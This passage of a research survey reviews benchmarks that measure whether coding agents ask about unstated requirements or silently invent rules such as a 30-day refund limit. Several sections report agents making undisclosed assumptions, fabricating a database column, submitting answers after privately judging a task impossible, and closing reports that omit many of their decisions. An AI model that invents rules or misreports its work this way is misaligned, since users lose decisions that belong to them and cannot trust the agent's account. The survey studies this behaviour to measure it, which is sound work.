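| Business semantics | 0.60 |
| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 |

Only 0.60 of the 4.53 points, or 13%, concern business semantics, which is about 98 points in the whole benchmark. This is partly because the repositories cover fields such as compilers, static analysis and scientific computing, where few decisions concern customers or money. Repository issues therefore contain few domain rules, though they are a good guide to how people phrase incomplete requests. Business applications and the policies of the organizations that run them are a better source of rules such as refund periods and late fees.

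Zhou and colleagues ran three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, twice on every task. The agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The best pair, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%, and the weakest, Codex with MiniMax-M3, resolved 17.8%. GPT-5.6-Sol then labeled each failed run with the earliest stage at which it departed from the reference answers, the reference plan or the correct code. Its labels matched the human consensus in 46 of 50 sampled cases. Failures to recover a requirement were the most common type for most pairs, at 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. The agents covered intent and scope best and often missed code structure and data semantics. For example, Codex covered only 41.9% of the data-structure points.

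This is good evidence that unstated requirements cause many failures, but weaker evidence about whether agents invent rules. The agents had no human to ask, and the labels don't show whether an agent told the user about its choice. The merged change also gives only the answer that one project adopted, and the issue may allow others. Some answers could probably be recovered from the repository while others were open, and the benchmark doesn't separate them. A builder who finds gaps this way would still have to sort each question into the four classes of support from the previous section.

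### Whether anyone knows the answer

After removing the rule, the builder has to decide what happens if the agent asks about it. In one design, a simulated client has the deleted answer. Trinh and colleagues use a language model to compare the agent's question with a stored list of gaps. The model returns the exact answer if the question targets a listed gap and "irrelevant question" otherwise. ClarEval uses a lookup table of keywords and prepared replies. If no keyword matches, the client replies that it has no specific requirements and asks the agent to follow standard best practices.

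That last reply would be a problem in a test of invented rules because it lets the agent use a common default. In a sample of 200 questions, the keyword table missed five that a language model judged valid. If the shop's client missed a question about the cancellation period in this way, the grader couldn't fairly call the agent's 30-day limit invented, because the agent would have asked properly and been allowed to use a default.

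In the other design, no answer exists because the shop has never set a cancellation period. If the agent asks, the client says so and leaves the choice to the agent. The benchmark then scores only whether the agent asked, declared an assumption, left out the time check or silently added a limit.

The first design can measure whether the agent's question was precise enough to get the answer, whether the agent used that answer, and how much asking improved the software. Its hidden tests can check that the software uses 45 days, but they will fail an agent that says it assumed 30 days and pass one that guesses 45 without saying so.

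Scoring only the agent's conduct avoids both errors, because the grade doesn't depend on matching a hidden number. It also works in harnesses without a tool for asking questions, since the agent can still declare an assumption in its final message. But it doesn't test whether the agent would have used a real answer well, and it requires a grader who can recognize an unsupported limit in the code, which is harder than running a test.

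The two designs can share tasks, because the agent sees the same files until it asks. A benchmark of invented rules should probably use the no-answer version for its main score, and run some of the tasks with a client that replies "45 days" to test whether asking improves the agent's work.

### HiL-Bench's criteria

HiL-Bench is the most carefully specified example of the design with a simulated client. Its annotators took programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and database questions from a benchmark called BIRD, then inserted three to five gaps into each. Every missing item has to meet seven criteria, and most of them would also suit the shop:

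| Criterion | Requirement | Use in a test of invention |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly arise in practice | Keep |
| Criticality | Without the answer, the result is wrong or unusable | Keep, but judge it by harm to the client |
| Objectivity | There is a single exact answer | Apply to the twin only |
| Vast search space | The agent can't find the answer by guessing or searching | Drop the ban on guessable answers |
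| Independence | Answering one gap doesn't reveal another | Keep |
| No contamination | The answer appears nowhere in the agent's materials | Keep |
| Non-contrived | The gap arises from the existing task | Keep |

Under the fourth criterion, Trinh and colleagues reject common defaults such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer could guess them. This rule suits HiL-Bench, which aims to make asking necessary and scores agents on how precisely and completely they ask. But it would exclude some of the best tasks for measuring invention. If the shop's real limit were 30 days, many agents might write 30 and match it by luck, but they would still have made the owner's decision without saying so. Familiar defaults are also probably the rules that agents are most likely to add and reviewers are least likely to question.

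Each HiL-Bench task also has to pass two automated checks. The reference models may solve it at most 5% of the time without help, and at least one model has to approach 90% when given all the answers. The second check would also work well for the complete twin. If agents can't build the cancellation feature even when the request states the period, the task is too hard to reveal much about invented rules.

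The first check doesn't apply to the gap version of the refund task. A task's pass rate can be as low as 5% only if its hidden tests require the missing answer, and this version's tests must not require it. Because they cover only what the request determines, agents should pass them about as often as they pass the twin's tests. A much lower pass rate would suggest that the tests still check the deleted rule, or that the edit damaged something else.

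It would also be a mistake to replace the 5% check with a filter that keeps only tasks on which current models invent a rule, because that selection would inflate the measured rate of invention. A fair estimate needs tasks chosen before anyone sees how the models behave on them.

### What paired versions reveal

For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and preparing sales reports. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

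They score completion (whether the agent did the work) separately from compliance (whether it respected the task's restrictions). Success requires both. Some of the results, in percent of runs, were:

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Agent asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
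| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, constraint gaps cut compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1. An agent that doesn't know its goal often gets stuck, and in almost a third of those runs it asks, whereas an agent that hasn't been told about a restriction can still finish. An agent can also finish without knowing the refund period, so agents may seldom ask about it.

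However, the 73-point fall does not measure how often agents invent rules, because the constraints in AM-Bench limit what the agent may access, and the scorer applies them even in versions that never mention them. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request prohibits opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints drops this prohibition and encourages the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. An agent that follows this suggestion and opens the packet fails. The equivalent mistake in the shop task would be to tell the agent to "apply the usual limits" and then count its 30-day limit as an invention.

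AM-Bench doesn't answer the agents' questions. Instead, Huang and colleagues estimate what answers would have been worth by using the complete version. Let $J$ be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked for information, and let $F$ be the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. The estimated result is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF$$

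The estimate keeps the original result for runs where the agent asked no question, and uses the average result from the complete version of the task for runs where it asked one. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and those runs all failed. The matching complete runs succeeded 64.8% of the time, so the estimated gain is 0.049 × 0.648, or about 3.2 percentage points. When the goal was missing, agents asked more often, and the estimated gain is 24.1 percentage points.

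The estimate avoids the quirks of a simulated client and needs no extra runs, but it is probably optimistic. It assumes that one question restores everything the complete version contains and that the agent then works as if it had known this from the start, so it ignores any violation that came before the question. For the refund task, a similar calculation could show roughly how much better the code would match the shop's policy if every agent that asked got an answer. It couldn't credit declared assumptions, which AM-Bench doesn't count as requests.

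The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked questions. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. With NullClaw excluded, asking rates differ more between models than between harnesses. Some of the extra questions in NullClaw were probably needless, which only the complete tasks show, because its asking rate there was also about 6 percentage points above the average of the others.

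The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of incomplete runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6-Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). A rate of invented rules therefore applies only to a model in a particular harness, and a benchmark run in only one harness could rank models differently from a benchmark run in another.

### How explicit the twin should be

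A complete twin is useful only if its wording settles the decision. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested how much detail makes a difference. They gave 72 people trained in requirements engineering one short Python task each, either suggesting meeting times or checking whether resources could cover a set of requests. The participants used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write the code. A third could start at once. Another third first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template that also asked for explicit behavioural obligations, such as conditions that must always hold, prohibited behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

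Without a specification, the programs failed an average of 21.54 of 33 hidden tests. With the short template they failed 19.67 (8.7% fewer), and with the longer one 11.38 (47.2% fewer). The failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions fell from 58.33% to 23.61% with the longer template. Participants who wrote no specification overestimated their code's test results by about 23 percentage points.

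The difference between the groups is large, but its cause is less clear. In a model that adjusted for other factors, the longer template's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). Participants with the longer template also had to think harder about the problem, which may have helped as much as the text they produced. The hidden tests relied partly on what Onagh and Nayebi call "plausible domain rules". The meeting task, for example, mentions "typical working hours" without defining them. Some of the improvement may come from participants who happened to choose the rules the tests checked.

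The experiment used a chat assistant rather than a coding agent, but it suggests that a builder should write the twin's rule as specific behaviour, such as "Accept cancellations up to and including day 45 after the order, and refuse them from day 46." A heading such as "Refund policy: time limits apply" adds structure but doesn't specify which cancellations to accept.

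## Benchmarks that test whether agents ask

Several existing benchmarks remove information from a task and test whether a model asks for it. With the refund task, they would work roughly like this:

1. The model receives the request without the 45-day limit.
2. If the model asks how long customers have to cancel, a simulated client answers "45 days".
3. Hidden tests check the finished code against the full request.
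4. A separate score rates the questions, for example by counting how many of the removed details the model asked about.

These benchmarks are designed to measure whether agents ask questions rather than whether they invent rules. Their results still show how often models fill gaps without consulting anyone, and their scoring rules determine how much doing so lowers a model's score.

### How often models ask

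*HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, rewrote the 164 short Python problems of HumanEval by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. One original problem asks for a function that returns a list with its elements "incremented by 1". The ambiguous version says "by a number", and the incomplete version stops after "incremented" and omits the examples. Combinations of these changes brought the total to 762 rewritten problems. The models could reply with code or with questions, and they wrote code in more than 60% of responses. For most models, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell by 35% to 52%.

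These models are now old, but Wu and Fard's difficulty in creating real gaps is still relevant. Changing "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array" may leave no gap because the problem's examples show the order, so they often added a wrong alternative, as in "descendingly or ascendingly". Incomplete problems drew more questions than the other types, but a sentence that breaks off after "incremented" is a strong hint that something is missing. Removing the 45-day limit from the shop's request leaves no such hint.

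*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes programming problems ambiguous only by deleting text. Two PhD students removed one to three details from each of 419 problems and wrote a key question and its answer for every deletion. In each round, the model either asks one question or submits its code. GPT-4o compares the model's question with the key questions and returns the answer to the one that matches. If none match, the model is told that this point contains no ambiguity.

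The main score for questions is the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR), which rewards asking key questions early. Let $n$ be the number of questions the model asks and $K$ the number of key questions. Let $h_i$ be 1 if question $i$ matches a key question the model hasn't asked yet, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1 / \log_2(i+1)}$$

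Suppose the shop's request omits both the refund period and the fee. A model that asks about the currency, then about the period, and then writes its code scores 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks only about the period gets a perfect score of 1/1, even if it then makes up a 10% fee, because the denominator covers only as many questions as the model asked. A second score, Optimal Round Adherence (ORA), would penalize this model for stopping early, but it counts rounds regardless of what the questions were about.

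DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best scores on both measures, with a TKQR of 0.30 and an ORA of 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, but asking every key question would have required 1.65. On tasks with two deletions, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time. Three of the five models compared always asked about missing decimal precision, but none asked about missing comparison rules, such as how to break ties, more than 12.5% of the time. Tie-breaking is probably closer to a business decision than decimal precision is.

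Not every deletion created a gap in the requirements. In one failure that Fang and colleagues describe, the annotators had removed an example from a problem about palindromes, and the model appended the reversed text. This broke a stated rule, because the problem still asked for the *shortest* palindrome.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested newer models on the same tasks and added 80 fully specified ones, where any question counts as a miss. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 seldom asked needless questions, but it asked only 15% of the key ones. Of the questions it did ask, 59% matched a key question. Full agent harnesses didn't solve the problem either. With Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code scored 9.6% and OpenHands 10.6% on F1, the harmonic mean of the same two measures.

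The follow-up also proposes a way to find questions worth asking. A model drafts many questions, each with two plausible answers, and writes three programs for each answer. The method keeps a question only if the two sets of programs reliably produce different outputs from the same input. For the shop, programs with 30-day and 60-day limits would treat a cancellation on day 45 differently, so the method would keep the question about the period. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the key questions, and half of the questions it asked matched a key question.

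### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

An agent that always asks would do well on tasks that always have gaps, so Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also tested in *Ambig-SWE* whether agents can tell when they need to ask. They had GPT-4o summarize each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the details needed to solve it. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words on average. Real issues that people had marked as underspecified tend to contain more code snippets and error messages than the summaries do, so the summaries are probably vaguer than most incomplete requests.

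The first experiment compared three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives | Can it ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue | No |
| Hidden | The summary | No |
| Interaction | The summary | Yes, and the prompt requires it to |

In the interaction condition, GPT-4o plays the person who reported the issue. It has the original text, the developers' discussion and the list of files to change, and it replies "I don't have that information" to any question these don't answer. All six models resolved more issues with interaction than without it, up to 74% more, but fewer than when given the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

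This is good evidence that answers help, but it says little about whether agents notice gaps, because the prompt told them that details were missing. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full issue or the summary at random and made questions optional. The prompts ranged from neutral to strongly encouraging. Some of the results were:

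| Model | Prompt | Asked about a full issue | Failed to ask about a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

The third column shows the rate of needless flags. Strong encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more often about both kinds of issue, and Llama asked about nearly everything. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the best models at coding in the group.

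These models are at least a year old, and the experiment looked only at their first three turns. The task was also easier than spotting a missing refund period, because a two-sentence summary looks very different from a full bug report, while a request that lacks only one rule looks complete.

The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code before asking. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. Reading first should reduce needless questions, since an agent that has found a rule in the code has no reason to ask about it.

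### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps in requirements become visible only after an agent has started work. In one HiL-Bench task, the agent must write a database query that counts "quick pit stops". Neither the database nor its documentation gives a threshold for "quick", which the agent discovers only by searching them. If it then decides that "quick" means under 25 seconds, it has invented a domain rule.

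Trinh and colleagues built 300 such tasks, half of them database queries and half software changes, each with three to five missing items. They use "missing" broadly. In 42% of cases a value is absent, in 36% the wording allows several readings, and in 22% two instructions conflict. The agent can call a tool named `ask_human()` at any point. Each question can unlock at most one item, and a question that doesn't target a specific gap unlocks nothing.

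In a test of whether finding the gaps takes exploration, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the missing items in the database tasks when it had only the task text and a tool for asking questions, and 61% when it could also inspect the database. A benchmark that allowed questions only before the agent had explored would therefore miss much of its ability to find the gaps.

The score, Ask-F1, combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a missing item, and recall is the share of missing items that the agent uncovers. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

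$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either fraction is low, which discourages an agent from asking about everything. Suppose a task has five missing items, and the agent asks 50 questions and uncovers four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} = \frac{0.128}{0.88} \approx 14.5\%$$

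An ordinary average would have given 44%. But the same formula can be lenient towards an agent that guesses. If an agent asks one good question and makes up the other four answers, its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%, so it scores 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50 questions. That ranking is reasonable if questions are a heavy burden on the user, but it would be a poor fit for a benchmark of invented rules, because four made-up rules could do the shop far more harm than 46 unnecessary questions.

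Each agent had three attempts at every task. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved at least once, with all the missing information supplied and with only the tool for asking:

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, with tool | Software, full information | Software, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
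| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best results with the tool, 38% for queries and 12% for software. Either way, the drop is very large, and most of it comes from information the agents could have had by asking. Ask-F1 ranged from 22.3% to 57.5% on queries and from 29.9% to 41.1% on software. Every model in the table uncovered less than 40% of the missing items in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents know so many common engineering patterns that they use one instead of asking. An agent could easily invent a 30-day refund limit in the same way.

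The GPT models rarely detected missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway. Telling the user this would have been valuable, but HiL-Bench gives credit only for questions asked through the tool, so an agent that states its assumption gets no more credit than one that hides it.

Newer models are better at this. In the paper's full ranking, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate with the tool, at 29% of all tasks, and the highest Ask-F1, at 53%. Scale Labs' current leaderboard lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. Both scores are higher than either of GPT-5.5's results, so the gap has probably narrowed a lot.

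### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether training could make a model better at asking questions. They trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns reward. The model earned 0.3 for a question that targeted a missing item and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of missing items it had uncovered.

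They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested each on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all rose. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it had not been trained on. This suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of typical gaps in one domain, although 30 test tasks per domain is a small sample.

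The reward favours asking quite strongly. In a task with four missing items, uncovering a new one earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, so a question raises the expected reward if its chance of success is above about 15%. Every task also contains several gaps, so the results don't show whether the trained model would avoid asking questions when a request is complete. Adding versions of the tasks with nothing missing to the training and test sets would help with both problems. The reward also has no penalty for inventing an answer. A model that asks nothing gets zero, whether it makes up four rules or tells the user that four decisions are open.

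### From answers to working software

An agent can ask the right question and still misunderstand the answer or lose track of it while coding. *SWE-Clar* (October 2026) separates asking, understanding the answer and using it in the code. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the original requests and the conversations between clients and freelancers, and two people with industry experience cross-checked the tasks.

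The agent first inspects the files and questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, after which it can't ask anything more. The benchmark then copies the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software, and the task counts as passed only if every acceptance test passes. In the other, it answers questions about the requirements (512 across the whole benchmark), and another model grades each answer as correct, partial or incorrect. For a shop, a question might be "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" The separation matters because an agent that saw this question while building the software would learn that some cancellations don't qualify.

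| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Requirement answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55.0 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.0 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.0 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39.0 | 73.2 |

The pass rates are uncertain by about nine or ten percentage points either way, so small differences between closely ranked models mean little. The effect of asking is much clearer. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without a client, 49% when it could ask questions, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions.

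Most of the remaining loss seems to come from questions that the agents never asked. On average, they ended the conversation with 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements fully disclosed, depending on the model. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. Of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed, the agents later described 2.8% to 6.4% incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% only partially. Misstating a disclosed rule isn't strictly inventing one, because the conversation established what the rule was, but the client still gets a rule that nobody chose.

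Agents also did better when they finished asking before they started to code. When GPT-5.6 Luna could mix questions with coding, it passed 26% of the tasks, compared with 49% under the standard procedure of asking first. GLM-5.3 Flash's pass rate fell from 39% to 13%. One possible reason is that agents confuse their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Agents in *SWE-Clar* can read the files during the conversation, so this result is consistent with the finding that agents need to explore before they can see the gaps. The best procedure may be to explore the files, ask questions and then write the code.

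*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between getting answers and writing correct code. In each of its 480 tasks, an agent has to rebuild an open-source project from a short, vague description. A simulated client has the omitted details and answers up to 16 questions from written records. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden constraints than Opus 4.8 (73.7% compared with 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer test cases (37.2%).

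One experiment varied the number of questions GLM-5.1 could ask on a subset of 50 smaller projects. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 increased the pass rate from 22.9% to 37.4%. Raising it to 24 uncovered more constraints, but the pass rate fell to 34.4%. This drop is small and comes from one model, so it is weak evidence that extra questions do harm. It does suggest that after a certain point the agent has trouble using the answers it gets.

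Peng and colleagues also report a fallback rate, the share of questions that match none of the client's records. It was 20% to 29% in the main runs. This rate would include both needless flags and sensible questions about decisions that the records don't cover, such as how to handle late refunds when the shop owner has never considered them.

### What an invented rule costs

Suppose the shop's real limit is 45 days, the request omits it, and the hidden tests include cancellations on days 44 and 46. Most of these benchmarks would treat five possible agents as follows:

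| What the agent does | Hidden tests | Credit for asking | Invented a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then writes 45 days | Pass | Yes | No |
| Silently writes 45 days | Pass | No | Yes |
| Silently writes 30 days | Fail | No | Yes |
| Writes 30 days and declares the assumption | Fail | No | No |
| Writes no time limit | Fail | No | No |

An agent that makes a lucky guess does as well on the tests as one that asks. The last three agents get identical test results, even though only one of them hid a made-up rule from the shop owner. The score for questions distinguishes the first two agents from each other, but not the last three.

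How much a wrong guess lowers the score depends on how the benchmark combines its test results. In *SWE-Clar*, one failed test fails the whole task. In *ICAE-Bench*, the agent loses only the cases that the guess affects. An invented rule that no test touches, such as a refusal to refund sale items, doesn't lower the score in any of these benchmarks unless a question about requirements happens to expose it. The separate question run in *SWE-Clar* could expose it, because an agent that answers "only full-price items qualify for a refund" would contradict the reference answer. However, the answer would only be marked incorrect, and the questions cover only the requirements the builders listed.

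Successful guesses seem common enough to matter. On *ClarifyCodeBench*, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked about five times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its non-thinking mode. Yet both solved 78% as many incomplete tasks as complete ones (39.1% against 50.0% for DeepSeek, 38.2% against 48.8% for Claude), so the pass rate alone doesn't show which model consulted the client. Claude may have inferred the missing details, guessed them or remembered the original problems, which are public. Asking may still help, since Qwen3-235B also asked very little and solved only 58% as many incomplete tasks as complete ones.

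A case from *Ambig-SWE* shows how hard these explanations are to separate. Qwen 3 Coder received a summary of an issue about two-digit years and had no way to ask questions. It recalled internet and operating-system standards, assumed that the program's cutoff year was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. This was a reasonable inference if the standards settle the matter and a lucky guess if they don't, but the tests pass in both cases.

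*SWE-Clar* shows another sign of the same problem. For each model, between 2.3% and 5.7% of the requirements had an incorrect answer in the question run but passed their tests in the building run. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, and others may reflect a better decision during coding, since the two runs are separate.

Benchmark builders can make lucky passes rarer by putting several gaps in each task. If a model guesses each missing value correctly 30% of the time, it passes 30% of tasks with one gap but fewer than 1% of tasks with four. HiL-Bench uses several gaps per task and also bans guessable answers, so a model that guesses instead of asking almost never passes.

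None of the six benchmarks counts invented rules in its scores. The closest is a category that Trinh and colleagues use when sorting failures, "fabrication", which means the agent made something up to fill a gap. In their example, the documentation states that a column named `economic_resilience` doesn't exist in the database, and GPT-5.4 uses it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". On the database tasks, the label applied to at most three failures for any model, with or without the tool for asking.

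That number can't serve as a rate of invention, because it covers only failed attempts and includes made-up columns as well as made-up rules. A far larger group, labeled "wrong beliefs", accounts for 76% to 89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures on queries. An agent that decided that a quick pit stop takes less than 25 seconds could easily end up in that group, alongside agents that misunderstood how the database works.

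## Finding invented rules in the delivered code

A grader usually has to find invented rules without a correct program for comparison. If the shop has never set a refund period, there is no right answer for a cancellation on day 31. The grader can still check whether the code treats some orders differently for a reason that isn't in the request or materials. The main ways to do this are to run the code on carefully chosen inputs, trace its conditions back to the materials, and compare several solutions to the same task.

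### Probe inputs

A probe is a pair of inputs that differ only in a field the request never made relevant. If the two outcomes differ, the code contains a rule about that field. The grader needs code that runs, a list of fields to vary and an ordinary case to start from. It returns a list of the fields that affect the outcome.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to look for discrimination. In each of its 343 tasks, a model writes a function that decides something about a person, such as whether they are suitable to be a journalist. The person's record includes relevant attributes, such as communication skills, and sensitive ones, such as gender and religion. A tool called Solar runs the function on records that are identical except for one sensitive attribute and flags the code if the results differ, so the test doesn't require a correct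 answer for each person.

Solar flagged between 28% and 61% of the programs that ran, depending on the model. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The example prompt also told the model to write a condition and choose which attributes it used, which encourages extra rules more than the shop's request does.

For the refund function, suppose the order table also records the customer's country. The starting case is an $80 order that a customer in France placed two days ago and that has not shipped. The function refunds $80. Changing one field at a time gives these results:

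| Change to the order | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Placed 29 days ago | Refunds $80 | No difference |
| Placed 31 days ago | Refuses | Candidate invention: a time limit |
| Customer in Canada | Refunds $80 | No difference |
| Shipped yesterday | Refunds $72 | Candidate invention: a fee |
| Customer paid $200 | Refunds $200 | Expected, because a refund returns what the customer paid |
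| Already cancelled | Raises an error | Convention settles this |

The grader can find the exact time limit by repeatedly halving the range between an accepted age and a refused one. This takes about nine runs if the range starts as 2 to 400 days.

A changed outcome is only a candidate, because the rule behind it may follow from the materials or from convention. A repair tool that Rabbi and colleagues built is stricter and forbids every attribute the task doesn't explicitly require. That makes sense for religion in a hiring function, but in the shop it would flag the check for repeated cancellations, because the request never mentions an order's status.

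Probes can also miss rules. Comparing day 2 with day 29 won't reveal a cutoff after day 29, and the grader won't find a rule that applies only to Canada without testing Canada. One rule can also mask another. If the starting order were 40 days old, the function would refuse it whether or not it had shipped, and the 10% fee would never appear. A rule that refuses refunds on sale items over $100 depends on two fields, so changing either one alone may have no effect. The grader therefore needs several starting cases, including some with unusual combinations of field values.

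A benchmark author who knows which decision the requirements omit can check each probe in advance. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 small programming tasks, each with two reference programs that should differ only in how they settle one open decision. An input qualifies as a probe only if the two programs produce different results on it. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, a radius of −2 qualifies because one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51, but a radius of 3.5 does not because both return the same volume. Each task also has three or four inputs on which the programs must agree, to catch unrelated differences between them.

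The shop's author could reuse the three solutions that check the gap version's tests. One has no limit, one has a 30-day limit and one has a 60-day limit. A cancellation on day 45 would not distinguish the 60-day solution from the one with no limit, so the author should add a much older order.

The probe also has to record every effect that matters. One of Mitsui's functions finds the smallest number in a list. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns 1 whether or not it also reorders the list, so the test has to inspect the list afterwards. A refund probe should record the payment, the order's status and any message to the customer, since code with an invented rule might pay the refund as store credit.

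Reference programs don't cover every possible reading. In eight of the 43 tasks that Mitsui first accepted, programs that a model wrote without guidance matched neither reference. Mitsui repaired five of these tasks and removed three. Even so, such probes work better than tests that a model writes itself. Of 600 test suites from three models, 42.7% contained no test that distinguished the two readings.

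### Tracing conditions to their sources

Probes work only for fields that somebody thinks to vary. Tracing instead has the grader list every domain condition in the code, then look for a line in the request or supplied files that supports it. Any condition without such a line is a candidate invention unless convention justifies it.

*From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce the list. Its system, built at the consultancy Cognizant, parses source files into syntax trees, searches them for conditional logic, validation guards, eligibility checks and threshold constants, and records the location of each match. A language model then restates each match as a plain-English rule with an actor, a condition and an outcome. For the refund function, one entry might read, "The shop refuses a refund to a customer who cancels more than 30 days after ordering."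 Because the search uses fixed patterns, it returns the same matches every time.

To recover requirements from undocumented software, Agrawal and colleagues treat existing code and tests as evidence of what the business wants. When sources conflict, their system gives tests priority over documentation. A benchmark can't treat files the agent wrote as evidence, since the agent's tests share the assumptions in its code. Only the request and the files that existed before the agent started can count as support for a rule.

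The grader also needs a standard for what counts as support. Fang and colleagues use a suitable one in CONTRA, their method for choosing clarifying questions. It treats a question as already answered only if a model can cite text that supports one answer *and* rules out the other. For example, "Refunds are available for a limited time" supports having a limit but doesn't rule out 60 days, so the code's 30-day limit would remain untraced. The shipping-date column shows which orders have shipped, but it doesn't support charging a fee for them. Removing this check from CONTRA lowered the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that matched a key question from 36% to 26%.

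Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews finished work. One model examines the request and the code changes without seeing the agent's closing report, while another extracts decisions from the report. On 40 single-function tasks from six Python repositories, the plugin listed 262 decisions:

| Where the decision appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the independent review | 116 |
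| Only in the agent's report | 89 |
| In both | 57 |

The agent's reports left out 44% of the decisions, so a grader can't rely on them to find invented rules. But the review also missed 89 decisions that the agent had reported, so one pass over the code is far from complete. Some of the apparent misses may be duplicates, since the plugin matches entries by overlapping wording. The decisions also include postponed work and ordinary coding choices, so 44% is not a rate of invented rules.

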